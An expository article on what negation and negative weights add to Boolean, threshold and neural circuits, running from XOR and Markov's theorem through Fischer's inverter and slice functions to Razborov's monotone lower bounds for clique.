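# What negation and inhibitory weights add to the circuits that neural networks compute

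## Circuits, threshold gates and the meaning of inhibition

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Activity in one unit raises the input to the next if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. This lowering is called inhibition. What can a network compute with negative weights that it cannot compute, or can compute only much less efficiently, without them? Complexity theorists have studied a closely related question since the 1950s, about circuits of logic gates in which NOT gates are forbidden or limited in number, and some of their proofs carry over to neural networks.

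### Gates and neurons

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. A Boolean circuit computes such a function with gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes input variables or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate outputs the result. The usual gates are AND (1 if all its inputs are 1), OR (1 if at least one is) and NOT (which swaps 0 and 1). A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that, even with NOT gates, almost all Boolean functions of n variables need circuits of size around 2ⁿ/n.

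A function is monotone if its output never falls when an input rises. AND and OR are monotone, but NOT is not. A monotone circuit has only AND and OR gates. *The Story of Sunflowers* (2025), an article on a combinatorics problem with applications to circuits, states that such circuits can compute monotone functions and no others.

Threshold gates bring circuits close to neurons. Chen, Oliveira and Servedio (2015), in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits*, define a weighted threshold function by integer weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold t. The output is 1 exactly when

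w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t.

A threshold gate with n inputs, all of weight 1, computes AND when its threshold t is n and OR when t is 1. For values in between, it outputs 1 when at least t inputs are 1. A gate with a single input x, weight −1 and threshold 0 computes NOT, since −x ≥ 0 holds only when x = 0.

A neuron computes σ(w·x + b), in the notation of *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022). It adds a constant b, the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function σ to the result. If σ returns 1 for arguments of at least 0 and 0 otherwise, the neuron is a threshold gate with t = −b. Modern networks more often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps z to max(0, z). It keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's output is graded.

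If every weight is non-negative, raising one input cannot lower the weighted sum, and the bias stays fixed. Neither activation function decreases when its argument rises, so the unit's output cannot fall. The same argument applies to each later layer, because none of its inputs have fallen. A network whose weights are all non-negative therefore computes a monotone function, whatever its size, depth or biases.

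### NOT gates, negative weights, negative biases and the word "not"

It is easy to slide between these four, and arguments about inhibition go wrong when that happens.

A NOT gate is active when its input is inactive. A neuron can implement it as ReLU(1 − x), which requires a negative weight and a constant positive input for that weight to cancel.

A negative weight lowers a gate's sum, which may or may not change the output. The gate x − y ≥ 1 fires only when x is present and y is absent, so y acts as a veto. The gate 2x − y ≥ 1 also has a negative weight, but it just computes x, because y can't bring the sum below 1 when x is present. Chen and colleagues treat negative weights in majority gates as equivalent to negation gates. Since −wy = w(1 − y) − w, a weight of −w on y with threshold t is equivalent to a weight of +w on NOT y with threshold t + w. A negative weight thus gives a gate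 access to a negated input, but whether the function stops being monotone depends on the other weights.

Trained language models contain negative weights that can be interpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron with 86 nonzero input weights in a language model whose weights are mostly zero. Six input channels that respond to verbs of speech ("said", "whispered", "shouted") excite the neuron through positive weights, and three that respond to words such as "thought", "believed" and "understood" inhibit it through negative weights. Someone who looked only at the positive weights would call it a speech-verb neuron and miss the words that inhibit it.

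Inhibiting a signal is also different from leaving it out. Backpack language models represent each word by several sense vectors and mix these with weights that depend on the context. The weights come from a softmax, which has no negative outputs. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Nikolentzos (2026) points out that context can therefore reduce the weight of a wrong sense but cannot make it negative, so nothing cancels whatever that sense still contributes. He subtracts one softmax from another, which allows negative weights while keeping the readout linear.

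A negative bias is a constant, so it makes a neuron harder to activate by the same amount on every input. By the argument above, a neuron with positive weights and a large negative bias is still monotone, although people sometimes say loosely that the bias "inhibits" it.

The word "not" is a piece of text, so a network can detect its presence with one positive weight. The network may well use inhibition to process the rest of the sentence, but it uses inhibition just as much in sentences without the word, as the speech-verb neuron shows.

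### XOR, worked through

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives a network that computes XOR with a single hidden unit between the inputs and the output. The inputs x and y connect to both the hidden unit and the output unit with weights of +1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit has threshold 1.5 and the output unit has threshold 0.5. Because the sums are whole numbers, the hidden unit's value h is 1 when x + y ≥ 2, and the output is 1 when x + y − 2h ≥ 1.

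| x | y | x + y | h | x + y − 2h | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit h is an AND gate with positive weights. The only inhibitory connection in the network runs from h to the output. If its weight is changed from −2 to −1, the sum in the last row becomes 1, the output unit fires, and the network computes OR, a monotone function, despite still having a negative weight.

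A circuit of threshold gates with only non-negative weights cannot compute XOR, no matter how many gates or layers it has or how its biases are set. Raising an input to such a circuit never lowers its output, but XOR falls from 1 to 0 when x = 1 and y rises from 0 to 1.

A single gate also cannot compute XOR, even with negative weights. The condition w₁x + w₂y ≥ t would have to fail at (0, 0), so t > 0, and hold at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so the gate also fires at (1, 1), where XOR is 0. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study of language models at the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to addition and call it the "parallelogram constraint". A single unit that fires for 1+4 and for 2+3 must also fire for 1+3 or for 2+4, so no unit can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate digits. The model they studied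 has intermediate units for particular pairs of digits. XOR therefore requires a hidden unit because of the parallelogram constraint, and a negative weight because it is not monotone.

A circuit without NOT gates can get around the monotonicity argument if it receives complemented inputs, meaning each variable together with its negation. Given x, NOT x, y and NOT y, it can compute XOR as (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). In *On Positive Computation*, Skapinakis (2026) writes complemented inputs by interleaving a string with its negation, so that 10 becomes 1001. He proves that a machine with no negation of its own can compute any polynomial-time function from inputs in this form, as long as the length of the output is predictable in a suitable sense. Monotonicity does not restrict these functions because it only constrains pairs of inputs where one is higher than the other. Whenever x rises,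 NOT x falls, so two different complemented inputs never form such a pair. Sometimes half the complements are enough, as when a circuit without negation checks that every bit of a string x is at most the matching bit of a string y, which requires only y and the complement of x.

### Monotone functions and monotone circuits

The word "monotone" can describe either a function's table of inputs and outputs or the parts of a circuit. Skapinakis uses "monotone" only for functions and "positive" for machines that work under the corresponding restriction.

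Every monotone circuit computes a monotone function, and every monotone function has at least one monotone circuit. One such circuit has an AND gate for each minimal set of inputs that suffices to make the function 1, and combines the results with OR. The number of these sets may be enormous. Circuits with NOT gates can also compute monotone functions. For example, when a binary adder adds the bits x, y and an incoming carry z, the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of the three are 1, which is a monotone condition. A common design computes this carry as (x AND y) OR (z AND (x XOR y)), even though XOR is not monotone, because the adder already needs x XOR y for the digit of the sum.

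In this small case negation is a convenience, since replacing the XOR with OR gives the same carry. But some monotone problems solvable in polynomial time have no polynomial-size circuits without NOT, as Skapinakis notes, and the gap in size between circuits with and without NOT can be exponential. Mikulincer and Reichman extend this to neural networks. A network that performs a monotone task may therefore still use inhibition, and banning negative weights may require a larger network even when the target is monotone.

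### Features and the circuits made from them

In language models, the natural units of explanation are usually features rather than single neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes features as functions that recognise specific properties of the input. For example, one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet is active when a text or an image concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. In the standard mathematical picture, each feature has a direction in a layer's activation space, and the layer's state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is.

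Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up some of the others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the extreme case of two features in one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough. One way is to store f₁ − f₂ and read off ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁), which requires negative weights even with only two features.

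A transcoder is a tool for finding features. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with blocks of ordinary neurons called MLPs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas the older sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A transcoder has far more units than a layer has neurons, but few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per word position.

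An attribution graph shows how these features affect one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input words, the candidate outputs and the errors left over from the imitation. The weight of an edge is the activity of the source multiplied by its linear connection to the target. With the attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen, a feature's total input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. These weights can be positive or negative. In the graph for the prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

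A positive feature circuit explains a feature or an output only by the joint presence of other features. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph of Ameisen and colleagues shows features for the three words activating features for their initials, which in turn activate a feature for saying "DAG". For the XOR network with x = 1 and y = 0, the same kind of explanation gives "x caused the output". That is true, but y also had to be absent, and an absent input has no node in the graph. A suppressed feature, which would be active if other features did not inhibit it, also has no node unless someone adds it by hand.

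### Why AND is the usual building block

Joint presence is AND, and a single ReLU neuron computes it:

ReLU(x + y − 1).

The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) computes the AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, because x + y − 1 is positive only when both inputs are 1. For k inputs, the bias is −(k − 1). The weights are positive, so the neuron is monotone even though its bias is negative. It is an exact AND only for inputs of 0 and 1. With x = 3 and y = 0 it returns 2, which matters because real features are graded.

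Adler and Shavit model a layer as computing many pairwise ANDs in parallel, because this task is simple enough for proofs but still has the interference that superposition causes. They concede that it misses the continuous character of real models. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses the obvious design, one neuron per pair, as its baseline. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m features, so this design needs 499,500 neurons for a thousand features. Sharing neurons between pairs greatly reduces the number when few features are active.

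The choice also has an algebraic reason. If a is the AND of x and y, every Boolean function of x and y is a weighted sum of x, y, a and a constant, in exactly one way. OR is x + y − a, XOR is x + y − 2a, "x without y" is x − a, and NOT x is 1 − x. Once a layer supplies all pairwise ANDs, the next layer needs only weighted sums, but most of these functions require negative coefficients. Non-negative coefficients produce only five of the sixteen functions: the two constants, x, y, and x AND y. OR is not among them, although a threshold gate can compute it with positive weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) calls hidden units with negative output weights "negative witnesses", because their activity is evidence that the answer is 0.

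## How few NOT gates suffice, 1957 to 1986

In 1957 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov determined exactly how many NOT gates each Boolean function needs if AND and OR gates are unlimited. Any function with a million inputs and one output needs at most 19 NOT gates.

### Markov's theorem

An increasing chain is a sequence of inputs in which variables switch from 0 to 1 and never back. Along such a chain a monotone function can rise but never drop. Other functions can drop from 1 to 0, perhaps several times. Let d be the largest number of drops that a function makes along any chain. Kochergin and Mikhailovich (2015), in *Some Extensions of the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions*, give Markov's formula for the minimum number of NOT gates:

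⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A monotone function has d = 0 and needs no NOT gate. XOR goes 0, 1, 0 as its two inputs switch on, so d = 1 and it needs one.

A chain on n variables has at most n steps. A single output must rise again before it can drop a second time, so d is at most n/2, rounded up. With several outputs, a step counts as a drop when at least one of them drops, so d can reach n. Fischer's 1975 survey, *The Complexity of Negation-Limited Networks*, gives the resulting maximum number of NOT gates needed as log₂(n + 1), rounded down for one output and up for several.

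### Parity of three bits with one NOT gate

The parity of x, y and z is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. As the inputs switch on, it goes 0, 1, 0, 1. It drops once, so one NOT gate should be enough. Let m be the majority of the three bits, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1 and is therefore monotone. Then the parity is

(x AND y AND z) OR ((x OR y OR z) AND NOT m).

| ones among x, y, z | AND of all three | OR of all three | m | NOT m | parity |
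|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a binary adder, m is the outgoing carry and the parity is the digit of the sum, so one NOT gate is enough for both outputs. A single threshold gate can compute the parity from the inputs and m, by outputting 1 when x + y + z − 2m ≥ 1. This is the XOR network of Rumelhart and colleagues with a third input, and it still has only one inhibitory connection.

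### Why the number is a logarithm

Take a circuit with r NOT gates and pick one that has no other NOT gate before it. Only AND and OR gates feed it, so its input is monotone, and along any chain its output switches at most once, from 1 to 0. Cut the chain at that switch. On each of the two pieces the gate's output is constant, so a circuit with r − 1 NOT gates gives the same results there. Let D(r) be the largest number of drops that r NOT gates can produce. Each piece contains at most D(r − 1) drops, and one more can happen at the switch:

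D(r) ≤ 2D(r − 1) + 1.

Since D(0) = 0, r NOT gates produce at most 2ʳ − 1 drops, so a function with d drops needs at least log₂(d + 1) NOT gates.

Kochergin and Mikhailovich use this induction to prove a more general theorem. They allow any monotone gates and count only the non-monotone ones, which must come from a fixed, finite list. The minimum then differs from Markov's by at most a constant. The list has to be finite because one threshold gate with many negative weights can replace many NOT gates. For example, the gate x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ ≥ 1 outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as its inputs switch on in order. Its output goes from 1 to 0 twice, so a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs two NOT gates to compute the same function. A gate with n inputs and alternating weights requires about log₂ n NOT gates. The number of inhibited neurons in a network therefore can't be used as a count of NOT gates.

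For the other direction, one has to build a circuit that meets the bound. Sarma and Wu (2009), in *Lecture 15*, present the construction with bounds that are slightly off; Roy, in *Mystery of Negations*, has the right ones. Let r be Markov's number for a function f. Define s(x) to be 1 if every chain going up from x has at most 2ʳ⁻¹ − 1 drops still ahead. Moving up a chain never increases the number of drops ahead, so s is monotone. Now define two functions:

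- A equals f where s = 1, and is 0 elsewhere.
- B equals f where s = 0, and is 1 elsewhere.

Neither A nor B drops when a chain crosses from s = 0 to s = 1, and each drops at most 2ʳ⁻¹ − 1 times in total. The original function is (s AND A) OR (NOT s AND B).

The circuits for A and B can share NOT gates, because only one of the two matters for any given input. Separate circuits would double the number of NOT gates at each stage. If the circuit for A negates a signal p and the circuit for B negates a signal q, one gate can serve both by negating (s AND p) OR (NOT s AND q). Each round then adds only one NOT gate and roughly halves the drops. For the parity of three bits, s is the majority, A is the AND of all three bits and B is their OR, which gives the formula above.

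Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2018) isolated the negation in another way in *Learning circuits with few negations*. They proved that a function whose value changes at most k times along any chain is the parity of k monotone functions, or the negation of that parity. Their monotone functions are nested, meaning that each is 1 wherever the next one is, so the parity is an alternating sum. The parity of three bits, for example, is t₁ − t₂ + t₃, where tₖ is 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. A network of threshold gates can therefore compute any Boolean function with negative weights only in its last layer. The monotone functions it subtracts may require an enormous number of gates, though, and Markov's theorem has the same weakness, because it puts no limit on the number of AND and OR gates.

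### Fischer's conversion

Fischer showed that limiting the number of NOT gates requires only a modest increase in the total number of gates. Any circuit on n inputs with C AND, OR and NOT gates, however many of them are NOT gates, has an equivalent circuit with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates and at most 2C + O(n² log² n) gates in all. (O means "at most a constant times".)

His construction has two parts. One is an inverter, a circuit that takes x₁, …, xₙ and outputs all their negations. The other is a version of the original circuit that receives these negations as extra inputs and has no NOT gates of its own.

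The smallest interesting inverter is a well-known puzzle. *A Curious New Result of Resolution Strategies in Negation-Limited Inverters Problem* (2020) traces it to Larry Wos, who posed it in an article on automated reasoning under the name "two-inverter puzzle". The task is to negate three signals with only two NOT gates. Fischer's method solves it. First compute t₁, t₂ and t₃, which say whether at least one, two or three of the inputs x, y, z are 1. These are monotone. Then use the two NOT gates as follows:

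p = NOT t₂

q = NOT (t₃ OR (t₁ AND p))

| ones among x, y, z | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | p | q | p AND q | p OR q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for p AND q is NOT t₁, p is NOT t₂, and p OR q is NOT t₃. Read as a binary number, pq is the number of zeros among the inputs, with 11, 10, 01 and 00 standing for three, two, one and none. The same holds for r NOT gates and 2ʳ − 1 inputs, which is probably the easiest way to remember why the number of NOT gates needed is logarithmic in the number of inputs.

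What remains is to get from the negated counts to the negated inputs. For x the formula is

NOT x = (NOT t₁ OR y OR z) AND (NOT t₂ OR (y AND z)) AND NOT t₃.

Each bracket compares a count over all three inputs with the same count without x. If x is 0, leaving it out doesn't change the count, so every bracket is 1. If x is 1 and there are c ones in total, the other inputs contain only c − 1 ones, so the bracket for c is 0.

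For larger n, the counts t₁, …, tₙ are the input bits in sorted order. A sorting network can produce them without negation, since the smaller of two bits is their AND and the larger is their OR. The inverter then negates the middle bit of the sorted list. If that bit is 1, all the bits before it are 1 too, and if it is 0, all the bits after it are 0. This leaves only half the list undecided, and AND and OR gates route that half into a smaller copy of the same circuit. Fischer and several later accounts left the last details to the reader. The blog post *Details Left To The Reader…* (2014) finally wrote them out, although its recursion swaps the blocks of zeros and ones.

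Most of Fischer's overhead comes from sorting the inputs n more times, leaving out a different one each time. *Improved construction of negation-limited circuits* (Beals, 1995) reduced the inverter to O(n log n) gates and O(log n) depth, which brings the whole circuit to 2C + O(n log n). Morizumi and Suzuki published a linear-size inverter in 2011, but it uses somewhat more than the minimum number of NOT gates.

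So allowing more than ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates saves at most about half the gates once C is much larger than the inverter. Fischer had no useful bound for circuits with fewer NOT gates, and these became a separate subject of study.

The conversion also requires depth, because each NOT gate has to come after the previous one. Santha and Wilson showed that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates are no longer enough for every function if the depth has to stay constant as n grows, as *A Note on the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions in Boolean Formulas* (2008) reports. A circuit that may be wrong on 1% of inputs, however, needs only about half as many. Blais and colleagues point out that the number of ones in nearly all inputs falls within a band around n/2 whose width is proportional to √n. If the output is set to 0 outside that band, the number of drops is at most proportional to √n, and the logarithm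 of √n is half that of n. They also proved that almost every function needs this many NOT gates.

### Moving all negation to the inputs

The second part of Fischer's construction moves all of a circuit's NOT gates to the inputs. For AND and OR gates it relies on De Morgan's laws, by which NOT (x AND y) equals (NOT x) OR (NOT y), and NOT (x OR y) equals (NOT x) AND (NOT y). Each gate gets a partner that computes the gate's negation from the negations of its inputs. A later gate that needs a negated signal takes it from the partner, so the circuit needs NOT gates only at the inputs, and its size at most doubles.

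The same conversion works for threshold gates, and there it removes negative weights. Take a gate g with integer weights that outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t.

Let P be the sum of its positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of its negative ones. As shown earlier, a weight of −|w| on x can be replaced by |w| on NOT x if the threshold rises by |w|. The gate g therefore outputs 1 when

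(sum of w·x over the positive weights) + (sum of |w|·NOT x over the negative weights) ≥ t + N.

The partner gate has to output 1 when g outputs 0, that is, when the original sum is at most t − 1. Multiplying by −1 turns this into −w₁x₁ − … − wₙxₙ ≥ 1 − t. Now the weights that used to be positive are negative, and the same replacement gives the condition for NOT g:

(sum of w·NOT x over the positive weights) + (sum of |w|·x over the negative weights) ≥ 1 − t + P.

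Both gates have only positive weights, of the same sizes as before. Both take the original inputs and their negations, and together they give the next layer a signal and its negation. Converting each layer this way removes every negative weight, at most doubles the number of gates and leaves the depth unchanged. If all weights are 1 and the threshold is k, the partner outputs 1 exactly when at least n − k + 1 of the negated inputs are 1. Jukna states this rule in *Boolean Function Complexity* as the duality of threshold functions.

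In the XOR network, the partner of the hidden unit h fires when NOT x + NOT y ≥ 1, and the output gate changes from x + y − 2h ≥ 1 to

x + y + 2(NOT h) ≥ 3.

The sum is 2 for (0, 0), 3 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1), as it should be. The network no longer uses h, so it is no larger than the original. The conversion replaces a unit that blocked the output when both inputs were present with one that supports the output when at least one input is absent. The converted network contains no inhibition, but it needs inputs that directly indicate when x or y is absent.

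The derivation assumes signals that are exactly 0 or 1, so it does not carry over unchanged to ReLU neurons with graded outputs. It also assumes that the negated inputs are supplied, which may take n NOT gates, or an inverter with about log₂ n. *A Note on the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions in Boolean Formulas* mentions circuits with extra "guess" inputs, for which one NOT gate is enough. Such a circuit counts as outputting 1 if some setting of the guesses makes its output 1. It can guess a complement yᵢ for each xᵢ, then use AND and OR gates to check that every pair contains at least one 1, and a single NOT gate to check that no pair contains two.

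### Slice functions

A list of n bits and their negations always contains exactly n ones. A circuit can do without negation whenever the number of ones in its input is fixed.

Suppose exactly k of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are 1. Then NOT xᵢ is equivalent to "at least k of the other inputs are 1", because k of the others are 1 if xᵢ is 0, and only k − 1 are if xᵢ is 1. This condition is monotone, so a circuit can compute it without a NOT gate. Wegener (1987), in *The Complexity of Boolean Functions*, credits Berkowitz with introducing this kind of substitute for a negated input in 1982.

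For example, when n = 4 and k = 2, a circuit that computes x₁ XOR x₂ can replace NOT x₁ with the majority of x₂, x₃ and x₄, and NOT x₂ with the majority of x₁, x₃ and x₄.

| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | majority of x₂, x₃, x₄ (NOT x₁) | majority of x₁, x₃, x₄ (NOT x₂) | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

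Putting the majorities into (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂) and simplifying gives

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄).

So XOR, which no monotone circuit can compute on all inputs, takes three monotone gates on this slice. The formula fails outside the slice. On 1110, for example, it returns 1, although x₁ XOR x₂ is 0.

A slice function is 0 on every input with fewer than k ones, 1 on every input with more than k, and either value on inputs with exactly k, so it is always monotone. For these functions, the substitutes give the correct output on every input. If there are fewer than k ones, each substitute is 0, so it can only lower the output of a circuit that already returned 0. If there are more than k, each substitute is 1 and can only raise an output that was already 1. Savage, in *Circuit Complexity IV*, shows that if a slice function has a circuit of size C with NOT gates, it has one without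 them of size at most 2C + O(n log² n). The factor of 2 comes from moving the negations to the inputs, and the second term from computing all n substitutes. Sorting each set of n − 1 inputs separately would take about n² log n gates, and Wegener credits the more efficient method to Paterson, to Valiant in 1986 and to his own work.

*A Negative Comment on Negations* (2021) takes this as evidence that negation does not determine how hard a problem is. For example, factoring may require enormous circuits, but for n-bit numbers with exactly n/2 ones, doing without NOT gates makes the circuits at most about twice as large. A lack of NOT gates therefore would not explain any difficulty in factoring those numbers.

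The argument is sound for a fixed slice, but a circuit normally must handle every slice. Any function f can be built from its n + 1 slice functions by selecting the one that matches the number of ones in the input. This requires testing for exactly k ones, meaning "at least k and NOT at least k + 1", and Wegener notes that this step has no monotone counterpart. Even if f is monotone, the slices do not yield a small monotone circuit for f. He also gives a general condition for replacing NOT xᵢ in a circuit for a monotone function f. The substitute must lie between f with xᵢ set to 0 and f with xᵢ set to 1. Such substitutes always exist, since f with xᵢ set to 0 is one, but computing them may be as hard as computing f.

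Slice functions are even easier to compute when gates can pass real numbers. Rosenbloom (1997), in *Monotone real circuits are more powerful than monotone boolean circuits*, allows gates that compute any non-decreasing function of two real numbers. He forms two sums of the inputs with positive weights, 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2ⁱ in the first and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2ⁱ in the second, where i runs from 0 to n − 1. If two different inputs have the same number of ones, the input with the larger first sum has the smaller second sum. Monotonicity therefore does not constrain how their outputs compare, and one final gate can assign any values to the whole slice. Every slice function then has a circuit of linear size, while most require exponentially many Boolean gates even with NOT. Nearly all of the computation happens in the final gate, however, and a neuron with a ReLU is far more limited than that gate.

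### Rare, but not dispensable

None of these methods eliminates the need for negation entirely. A circuit can invert a million signals with 20 NOT gates, but no fewer. Negated inputs must still be produced somehow, and the slice trick works only if the number of ones in the input is known in advance.

By 1975, Fischer knew that NOT gates could reduce the total number of gates even for monotone functions, which can be computed without them. One example is the product of two n × n matrices of bits, with OR in place of addition. Mehlhorn and Paterson proved that computing this product without NOT gates takes exactly 2n³ − n² gates. With NOT gates, Fischer and Meyer had needed only slightly more than n^2.81. Fischer asked how large such a gap could become, and could not rule out that it grows exponentially.

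## Exponential lower bounds for circuits without negation, 1985 to 2025

NOT gates can make a circuit for a monotone function exponentially smaller. Éva Tardos proved this in 1988, thirteen years after Fischer asked how large this saving could be. She used a method that Alexander Razborov published in 1985, when many researchers hoped to settle whether P equals NP by studying circuits.

### Why monotone circuits looked promising

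P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices with an edge between every two of them. Checking a proposed set of k vertices is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether such a set exists.

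Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so a proof that clique needs larger circuits would show that P and NP differ. Sipser (1992), in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*, reported that many researchers considered this the most viable route. Yet the best lower bound for a problem in NP was only about 3n gates. Researchers therefore turned to restricted circuits, which Sipser calls "handicapped" models. Adding an edge to a graph never destroys a clique, so clique is a monotone function and forbidding NOT gates was a natural restriction. Even without NOT gates, the best lower bound for a function with one output was 4n gates before Razborov, according to Cavalar, Kumar and Rossman (2020), in *Monotone Circuit Lower Bounds from Robust Sunflowers*.

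Razborov proved that monotone circuits for finding a clique of size k among n vertices need at least n^(ck) gates, for some constant c > 0 and any k up to log n. At k = log n the bound is n^(c log n), which grows faster than any polynomial. Błasiok and Meierhöfer (2025) point out in *Hardness of clique approximation for monotone circuits* that the same bound for circuits with NOT gates would prove that P and NP differ.

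### Matching, an easy problem with the same bound

Razborov also proved a lower bound of n^(c log n) for bipartite perfect matching. The input is a graph with n vertices on each side, say n workers and n jobs, with an edge wherever a worker can do a job. The output is 1 if each worker can take a different job that they can do. Adding an edge never changes the output from 1 to 0, so this function is monotone too.

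But matching is in P, as Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 with a polynomial-time algorithm that works even for non-bipartite graphs. Matching therefore has small circuits, but only if they use NOT gates. A large monotone lower bound could no longer count as evidence that a problem is hard in general.

An algorithm that László Lovász described in 1979 to test for a perfect matching illustrates what negation contributes. Make an n × n table with a random number for each edge that is present and 0 for each edge that is absent, and compute its determinant. For n = 2 the determinant is x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁. In general it is a sum of n! products, one for each way of pairing all workers with all jobs, and some of the products have a minus sign. A product is nonzero only if every edge in its pairing is present, so the determinant is 0 if there is no perfect matching. If there is one, the determinant is almost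 certainly not 0, because random numbers rarely cancel exactly. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in about n³ steps by subtracting multiples of one row from another, without listing the n! products. The permanent, which is the same sum with only plus signs, has no known efficient algorithm.

*Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) describes the gap between circuits with and without negation as a disappointment to theorists who had hoped to settle P versus NP with monotone bounds. *The Story of Sunflowers* treats negation as a major barrier to such a proof. Skapinakis explains that researchers still read monotone bounds as separations between restricted versions of complexity classes, analogous to the separations they believe hold for the unrestricted classes. A problem like matching is ideal for studying what negation adds, however, because it is easy with NOT gates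 and hard without them.

### Razborov's method, applied to clique

The method turns a circuit into a much simpler one by replacing its gates one at a time. Each replacement adds only a tiny error on a chosen set of test inputs, but the resulting simple circuit performs badly on those inputs, so the original circuit must have had very many gates.

For clique there are two kinds of test graph:

- **Small cliques.** Choose k vertices at random and put an edge between every two of them, with no other edges in the graph. The correct output is 1.
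- **Complete multipartite graphs.** Give each of the n vertices one of k − 1 colours at random and put an edge between every two vertices of different colours. Among any k vertices, two share a colour and have no edge between them, so the correct output is 0.

The test graphs without a k-clique have far more edges than those with one. For n = 1,000 and k = 11, an 11-clique has 55 of the 499,500 possible edges, while a multipartite graph has about 90% of them. A monotone circuit has to accept the sparse graphs and reject the dense ones, even though adding an edge can never change its output from accept to reject.

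The simple circuits, called approximators, are ORs of at most M clique indicators, each for a set of at most ℓ vertices, where ℓ is much smaller than k. The clique indicator for a set S of vertices is the AND of the variables for all edges within S. An input variable is already an approximator, since a single edge is a clique on two vertices.

The proof goes through the circuit from the inputs to the output. At an OR gate, it combines the lists of indicators from the two incoming approximators. The combined list computes exactly the OR of the two approximators, but it may be too long.

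At an AND gate, the proof pairs every indicator from one list with every indicator from the other, and replaces "S is a clique and T is a clique" with "S ∪ T is a clique". On a small clique the two conditions are equivalent, because if S and T both lie inside the clique, so do all the edges between them. On a multipartite graph the new condition is stricter, so it can't cause a wrong acceptance. The proof then deletes every set with more than ℓ vertices. A deletion can cause a wrong rejection, but only for small cliques that contain the deleted set, and these are at most a fraction (k/n)^ℓ of all small cliques.

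An AND gate can produce a list of M² sets, which has to be reduced to M using sunflowers. A sunflower is a family of sets in which every two have the same intersection, called the core. The rest of each set is a petal. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5} form a sunflower with core {1, 2}. Whenever the list contains a sunflower with p petals, the core replaces all p of its sets.

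Suppose the list contains five edges that all meet at one vertex v. The core is {v}. It contains no edges and so imposes no condition, which makes the approximator the constant 1. This change rarely causes an error on the test graphs. With k = 11, each of the five edges is missing from a multipartite graph with probability 1/10, independently of the others. All five are missing in one case out of 100,000, and in every other case the original OR was already 1. On the small cliques the correct output is 1, so changing to 1 causes no error.

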